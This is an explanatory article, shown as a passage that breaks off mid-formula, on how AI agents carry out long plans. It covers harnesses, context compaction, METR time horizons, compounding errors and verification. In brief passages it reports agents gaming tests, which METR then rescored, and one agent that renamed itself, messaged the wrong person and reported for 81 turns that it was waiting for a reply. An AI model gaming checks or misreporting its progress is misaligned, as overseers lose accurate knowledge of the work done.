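# Long Plans Carried Out by AI Agents: What Makes a Plan Executable and How Success Tests Shape the Result

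## What it means for an AI agent to carry out a long plan

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can edit files, run programs, search the web and send messages for hours or days at a time. By 2026 people were handing agents whole projects, such as rewriting a program in another language, proving a famous theorem or keeping a factory stocked with parts. Projects of that size need a plan and a way to check whether each part of it has succeeded.

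### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. When a user types a request, the harness, which is the software around the model, combines it with standing instructions and a list of the tools the model may use. The model reads this combined text, called the prompt, and replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model writes a message with no tool request and control returns to the user.

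In the plain loop, a run ends when the model writes a closing message. The loop doesn't check that message against the files on the disk, so a run that produced a broken program can end with the same report of success as one that produced a working program. Telling them apart requires a separate check.

Besides the software that passes text back and forth, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, counts as part of the harness the closed environment in which commands run, the storage for notes, the rules for retrying failed steps and any machinery for starting further agents. The choice of harness can change a model's behavior a good deal. In *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 20 very large software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per attempt in one harness and 4.8 million in another.

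### Why a run of days does not fit in one context window

During a run, a model can take into account only what is in its prompt. The prompt's maximum length, called the context window, covers what the model writes as well as what it reads. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows from 200,000 tokens (Claude Opus 4.5) to 1.05 million (GPT 5.6 Sol). It gives the length of *War and Peace* as about 753,000 tokens, so the whole novel would fit in the largest windows.

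An agent can fill a context window of a million tokens in an afternoon. Suppose each step takes ten seconds and adds 1,000 tokens, for a command and its output. The prompt reaches a million tokens after 1,000 steps, or a little under three hours. The harness sends the whole history again at every step, so the total the model has read grows much faster than the prompt. If each step adds *k* tokens, the prompt after *n* steps is *kn* tokens long, and the model has read *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, here about 500 million. Storing the results of earlier reading saves most of the repeated computation, but it does not make the window larger. Input also far exceeded output in the logs that Desai and colleagues collected from 1,300 attempts, at 36.3 billion tokens against 192.7 million.

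A model also recalls the text in its window less accurately as the window fills, according to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls this "context rot" and reports it for all models, though the effect is milder in some than in others.

Agents commonly continue a long run through compaction or a fresh session. In compaction, the harness replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compacts a run, it keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and the five most recently opened files, and drops redundant tool output. For a fresh session, the harness closes the run and starts a new agent with an empty window and a handoff document. *Long-running Agents*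 (Osmani, 2026) uses Anthropic's comparison of a run without good records to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

Whether compaction or a fresh session works better depends on the model. In an account of harnesses for building whole applications, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its perceived context limit. Fresh sessions fixed this, but compaction alone did not. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, so the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues more generally that harnesses contain assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve. Results about long runs therefore need to be read with the model and the harness in mind.

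Belcak and colleagues ran the same tasks from six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) with the full history and with frequent compaction. Accuracy shifted by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, and by between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT 5.6 Sol, which is close to no loss. Desai and colleagues report a much worse result. In one harness, none of the 71 attempts that went through compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those that did not.

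These findings can both be right. Belcak and colleagues varied the compaction and little else, so their comparison isolates its effect. But many of their tasks were short, and on two of the coding benchmarks the median full history was 17,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the other study, the attempts that reached compaction had already run long, perhaps because they were stuck, so the trouble may have started before the summary. Neither study shows what happens to a project that passes through dozens of summaries over several days.

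A summary of fixed size is certain to lose some information, though. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that tosses coins through a tool and must later report the outcome of one particular toss, which the summary will eventually leave out. The agent can avoid this by keeping the full record in a file outside its context window and looking up the entry when needed. In a project that lasts for days, the plan is the most important record to keep.

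### Plans, units of work and success tests

A plan for a long run consists of a goal, the units of work that lead to it, the dependencies between those units, and a test for each unit. A unit of work is a piece that an agent can do and test without finishing the rest. For example, "Write the function that reads dates, and check it against these forty examples" is a unit, but "Improve the code" is not, because it gives no way to tell when the work is done. A dependency graph records which units an agent must finish before others can count as finished.

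A success test is any procedure for deciding whether a result is acceptable. It may be a program that checks a mathematical proof line by line, a suite of automated software tests, or a person's review of the result. Verification means applying such tests during the work or at its end. Evaluators often use held-out tests, which are hidden from the agent while it works so that it cannot tailor its work to them.

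Osmani describes a very small system with all of these parts, which programmers call the Ralph loop. A short script picks the next unfinished item from a task list, gives it to an agent with the relevant notes, runs the tests, writes what happened to a progress file, marks the item as done, failed or blocked, and starts again. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, but the plan carries over because it is stored in ordinary files.

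Passing the test is different from reaching the goal, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has notation that helps to separate the two. It defines a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the condition that the final state must meet, *I* is the set of conditions that must not break along the way, *A* is the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* is the budget. An agent completes the task if the final state meets *G*. It completes the task within the rules only if every action also belongs to *A* and everything in *I* still holds. For example, an agent that repairs a database query but wipes the customer records has met *G* and broken *I*.

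A success test is a procedure for checking whether *G* holds, and most are partial. A test suite tries only some inputs, and we have to infer the results for the others. Few suites test *I* thoroughly.

### Four measures of length

People may call a task long by any of four measures. Human time is how long a skilled person would need without AI. Run time is how long the agent works by the clock. The other two are the number of actions the agent takes and the number of tokens it reads and writes.

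An agent's run time can differ greatly from the time a human would need for the same work. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on a program that Epoch AI judged would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At forty hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly six to fifty times the run time. The wide range reflects the fact that the human time is an estimate rather than a measurement.

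Such gaps arise partly because agents take fewer steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, explains that agents often write in one go what a person builds up by trial and error, and that they have less to look up. METR's "time horizon" is based on how long tasks take people, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for eight hours.

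Run time can also overstate how much work an agent does. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only briefly before and between these waits.

Counting an agent's actions can overstate the length of a task, because failures produce actions too. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, since repeated mistakes can turn twenty operations into eighty. In one of their examples, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98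 actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes.

Token count is the least informative of the four measures of work done, because it depends heavily on the harness and most of the tokens are text the model has already read. Attempts that used more tokens also did not do better. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

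### Length as dependence

None of these quantities quite captures what makes a task long. METR considers solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row to be a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could split up the problems and finish within the hour. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

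A dependency graph shows the difference. The thousand problems are a thousand points with no arrows between them, so a wrong answer to the twelfth doesn't affect the thirteenth. The debugging job is closer to a chain. Later repairs depend on early conclusions, including wrong ones, and extra workers help little because each step has to wait for the one before it. The agent also doesn't know the whole chain at the start and discovers parts of it by working.

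Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon, whatever its step count, if success depends on the agent remembering the current state, keeping later steps consistent with earlier ones, or recovering from problems along the way. Chen and colleagues define the horizon as the number of sequential decisions a task requires, but they distinguish it from the size of the model's context window and from the system's ability to keep information between sessions. An agent that keeps good records can complete a long task with a small window, and a huge window does not help a new session that starts with nothing in it.

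### Who writes the plan

In the simplest arrangement, a person writes the plan and the agent executes it. The person can check it for gaps before the run starts, but has to foresee what the agent will need to know. Anthropic's early harness for building applications worked this way and required a detailed specification from the user.

A later version had the system write its own plan. A planner agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. For a program that makes simple video games, the specification listed 16 features in ten stages. Without the planner, the coding agent started building at once and produced a less complete application. The engineer had the planner avoid technical detail, out of concern that an early error there would spread into everything built on it. Before any coding began, an evaluator agent and the coding agent agreed on what "done" would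 mean for each stage. This arrangement saves the user a great deal of work, but it also lets the system set the standard by which it will judge itself, constrained only by the user's few sentences.

A team of agents can also share a plan. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run of about eleven days in August 2026 in which many agents worked in parallel on one dependency graph. Each unit of work was a "card", which contained a single theorem statement and, once the platform had accepted it, a proof. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the rest, including the other statements in the graph, and usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it.

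Teams also have to coordinate, and Anthropic observes in its work on swarms of agents that this gets much harder once the agents depend on one another's results. According to Osmani, the coding company Cursor first let agents of equal rank write to the same files, using locks. The locks became a bottleneck, and the agents began to avoid committing to anything. In Cursor's later design, planners issue tasks, workers each carry out a task without talking to the other workers, and judges decide when a round is finished.

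Whoever writes the plan, the run will stop when the model writes its closing message or the budget runs out. It is harder to say when a long plan will reach a correct end without a person steering it.

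## How the length of task an agent can complete is measured

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete alone. It is the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reasoning that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. The time a task took human experts also predicted quite well whether a model would succeed at it.

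### Timing the people and running the agents

METR's current method uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail. To measure the human time, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person took two hours and another took eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. The ordinary average would be five, because it gives more weight to the slow attempt.

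METR has less human data than the number of tasks suggests. Each task typically had about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. The data are scarcest for long tasks. In the original study, people ran out of time after eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in the current suite that should take eight hours or more.

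METR runs the agent six times independently on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent gamed the test and rescore them where necessary. This process usually produces a usable figure, but it did not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

The next step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time of the task, METR gives a formula equivalent to

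log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(log *h* − log *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR estimates *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

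Take an agent with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, values close to those that METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so log *t* must be 2.31 below log *h*. The 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of *h*, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. The same curve gives a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task and 33% on a forty-hour one.

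The same agent has a horizon of a day and a half of office work if it must succeed half the time, but a little over an hour if it must succeed four times in five.

### The trend and the latest values

Models' 50% horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of about 7 if it doubles every 131 days.

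Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same. The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

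The table gives METR's estimates for some of the models. The first four rows are the January 2026 figures, and the interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
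| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The suite was nearly too easy for the models in the last two rows. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and none is longer than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

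On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The longer tasks make the new figure hard to compare directly with the table.

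The November post also reports weaker results on work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

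### How firm the numbers are

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the high scores are probably real, but a few tasks can change the estimate a lot.

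In a logistic fit, failures on easy tasks can also raise a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR's analyst changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve predicts more success on very long tasks, where there is little data to contradict it.

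The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks at the top of the range are probably there only because someone overestimated their length. A rough correction would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR's analyst is very unsure of the size of the reduction.

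Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR leaves these attempts out of its averages, so a task that defeats most people can look as short as it was for the one person who completed it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the models by a similar factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

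Equal proportional increases in horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that, for AI systems, difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the curve is close to a straight line.

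### From a 16-hour horizon to two days of unattended work

METR warns against several of the assumptions that would lead someone to conclude that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of work unsupervised.

The sixteen hours are how long the task would take a person, so a successful run might take the agent only a few hours. The horizon also does not measure how well an agent would use another day and a half of run time.

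The sixteen hours also reflect the pace of people who had never seen the project before, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. They may have spent much of that time learning things a regular team member already knows. Someone familiar with the code might finish the same task in a fraction of the time, in which case the agent would save that person less than two working days.

A measured time horizon also applies only to work that resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scored by a program. Most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the work as a whole. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

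AI companies and research groups have found similar results when testing models on their own work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

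*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. These figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting the models' scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons, and the conversion could be well off. If it made the horizons too long by a factor of three, OpenAI's gap would still be about elevenfold.

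The measured horizon understates what agents can do on some projects. Cotra points to agents that have written a C compiler or moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications in March 2026, when the measured figure was about twelve hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon can therefore fail at a vague half-hour request yet complete a precisely specified task that would take a person a month.

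Even if the work resembles METR's tasks, a 50% success rate is low for a plan with many parts. If a plan has ten units of work that succeed or fail independently, and the agent gets one attempt at each, the chance that all ten succeed is 1 in 1,024 when every unit is as long as the agent's 50% horizon. At the 80% horizon, it is about 11%. To have an even chance of finishing the plan, the agent needs a success rate of about 93% on each unit. On the curve from the earlier example, which has a 12-hour horizon, that means units of about nine minutes. This figure is rough because the curve fits poorly for short tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because the result would depend heavily on a few broken tasks.

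When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, and only if the agent can find out that it has failed. In METR's evaluation, the scoring program identifies the failures afterwards. Someone who returns to a finished project after two days has no list of failures unless the plan included tests that could produce one.

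### What the time horizon can show about plans of several weeks

METR chooses tasks that cannot easily be split into independent pieces. A plan that lasts for weeks is mostly made of such pieces, so its total length is a poor guide to whether an agent can carry it out. The time horizon is more useful for deciding how large each piece should be, provided the planner uses the horizon for a high success rate and expects agents to do worse on real work than on the benchmark.

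Cotra thinks the concept may start to break down at several weeks of human work. A month-long software project is easier to divide than an hour of debugging, and projects of several years nearly always have to be divided. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, then agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

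Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that is never written into the task list. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding to carry it out might take two months. The time horizon does not measure this planning work, or whether the finished pieces fit together. But agents are cheap and patient enough that they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Cotra therefore thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for a large class of software projects, but was unsure in March 2026 how far it would go.

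One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. By that measure, a year's worth of small independent repairs would be a short task, but a mathematician's year of work on a single hard conjecture would probably still count as long.

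## Why errors build up over a long plan and what checking changes

People often argue that agents cannot carry out long plans because even a small chance of error at each step makes an error somewhere almost certain. They assume that every step is equally likely to succeed, that the steps succeed or fail independently, that the plan needs every step, and that nobody corrects mistakes.

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, two in a row succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* in a row with *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is about two in a billion.

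*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore make the feasible plan ten times as long.

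The assumption that errors are independent matters a great deal, because the share of runs that succeed depends on how errors are spread across runs, which average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose nine in ten 2,000-step runs have no errors, and in the tenth the agent misunderstands the task and gets 1% of its steps wrong. Average accuracy is still 99.9%, but 90% of the runs succeed, instead of the 13.5% expected if errors were independent.

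Many plans also don't need every step to succeed. An error in one of a thousand separate problems doesn't affect the others, and a plan that needs only one of three independent approaches to work, each with a 50% chance, succeeds 87.5% of the time. The formula applies only to chains of dependent steps.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines with task length *t* in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon *T*₅₀ is the agent's half-life:

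*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.322 times its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

The best model in the data Ord used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close to the prediction, given the noise. Most of the pairs that METR has estimated with its larger task suite fit less well:

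| Model | 80% horizon predicted from the half-life | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon divided by its 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 1 hour 9 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 hour 43 minutes | 42 minutes | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 hour 53 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 0.26 |

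Noise in the human times explains some of the gap. METR's rough correction for it gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is then 0.17, still about half of what the half-life model predicts.

A ratio this small is to be expected if tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for the agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Within each group, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322. For the two groups combined, the 80% horizon is 44 minutes and the 50% horizon is 4 hours 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The 80% horizon is short because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even at that length, while the 50% horizon is much longer because the agent still completes nearly all of the easy ones.

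*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that a model's repeated attempts at a METR task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An 80% success rate may therefore mean that a fifth of a plan's units fail every time, rather than that every unit needs an occasional retry.

### Whether the risk changes during a task

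Ord withdrew the claim of a constant failure rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on, and the fitted rate fell for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The curve's shape parameter was typically about 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. That matches the table much better than the 0.322 implied by a constant rate.

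Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Many uses need at least 99% reliability, and it is not clear from the data which curve is right at that level.

Zhao disputes the conclusion that risk falls *within* a task. In the mixture above, each task has a constant failure rate, but the combined curve looks like one with a falling rate because the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy group. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a ratio of a quarter or less could come from tasks with constant failure rates or from tasks with rising ones, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show whether risk falls within a task.

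If every task has its own constant failure rate, passing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as passing a four-hour task with the same rate once. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. An analysis that Zhao cites found it shorter by a factor of only about 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this means that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, or that long tasks are harder per minute from the start.

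Zhao's own estimates for the leading models mostly agree, but they depend heavily on which tasks are included. In the newer METR data, nine of ten leading models show the effect clearly when Zhao uses all the tasks, and none does when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed on. Correlated attempts could also produce the effect. To distinguish a rising risk from tasks that were harder from the start, an experimenter generally has to look at individual steps, not just whether the agent finished the task.

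### Experiments on single steps

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which the model needs no plan and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out their reasoning first.

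All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the history alone caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training, because a model that learns to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were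 no less prone to it.

Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes and could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5's error rate had been constant, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps would mean about one error every 3,000 steps.

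These results date from 2025. Zhao's experiments from November 2026 show that reasoning has not solved the problem, at least for small models. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao ran 100 chains eight times at each length.

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Asking for more steps made the model less accurate on the same first 24. Three repetitions confirmed the effect. In one of them, on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

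Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. The restart shortened the lists and removed the earlier reasoning, so the experiment does not show which change lowered the error rate.

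Both studies used artificial tasks, and neither gave the models tools or a chance to test their work. They still show that the error rate per step depends on what is in the model's context, and that short units with a clean, correct starting point can lower it. A project needs a way to check each unit so that the next one has that starting point.

### What a check does

The argument's assumption about repair is the easiest to change. Ord noticed that people's success on METR's tasks falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but the measured figure was above 20%. People may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, although combining results from people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

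A success test lets an agent correct mistakes systematically. If an agent gets 90% of its units right, it produces 900 good units and 100 bad ones in 1,000 attempts. A test that accepts every good unit and catches 95% of the bad ones rejects 95 and lets 5 through, so 900 of the 905 accepted units are right, or 99.4%. The agent then redoes the rejected units, and the same proportions apply to the new attempts.

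In general, if a unit is right with probability *q* and the test catches a bad unit with probability *d*, the chance that an accepted unit is right is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))

For a plan of 100 units with *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Share of bad units caught | Chance that an accepted unit is right | Chance that all 100 are right | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 0.003% | 100 |
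| 50% | 94.7% | 0.45% | 105 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 57% | 110 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 89% | 111 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 99% | 111 |

A test that catches half of the bad units hardly helps, because about five still get into the finished project. A test that catches 95% lowers the expected number to about one half, which gives the project a reasonable chance of success. Retries add little work in either case, because an agent this good seldom needs one.

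Improving the agent and improving the test help about equally here. Starting from the 95% row, halving the agent's error rate raises the chance of a perfect project from 57% to 77%. Halving the share of bad units that the test misses raises it from 57% to 76%. A planner can work on whichever is easier to improve.

### False alarms and the spacing of checks

Tests also reject good work. If a test wrongly rejects a good unit with probability *f*, the chance that it accepts any one attempt is

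*A* = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)

If each attempt at a unit is right with probability *q*, and a check rejects bad units with probability *d* and good units with probability *f*, then the check accepts an attempt with probability *A* = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*). The agent needs 1/*A* attempts per unit on average, and an accepted unit is right with probability *q*(1 − *f*)/*A*. With *q* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.95, raising the false alarm rate *f* from 0 to 10% raises the expected attempts for 100 units from 110 to 123 and lowers the chance that all 100 are right from 57% to 54%. At a false alarm rate of 50%, the agent needs 220 attempts on average and the chance drops to 33%, because every unnecessary retry gives the agent another opportunity to produce a bad unit that the check misses.

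The planner also has to decide how often to check. Suppose a chain has 2,000 steps at 99.9% accuracy, a check costs as much as ten steps, and it always finds an error but cannot say where the error is. After a failed check the agent repeats everything since the last successful one. If the agent checks every *m* steps and each check costs *c*, the expected cost per finished step is

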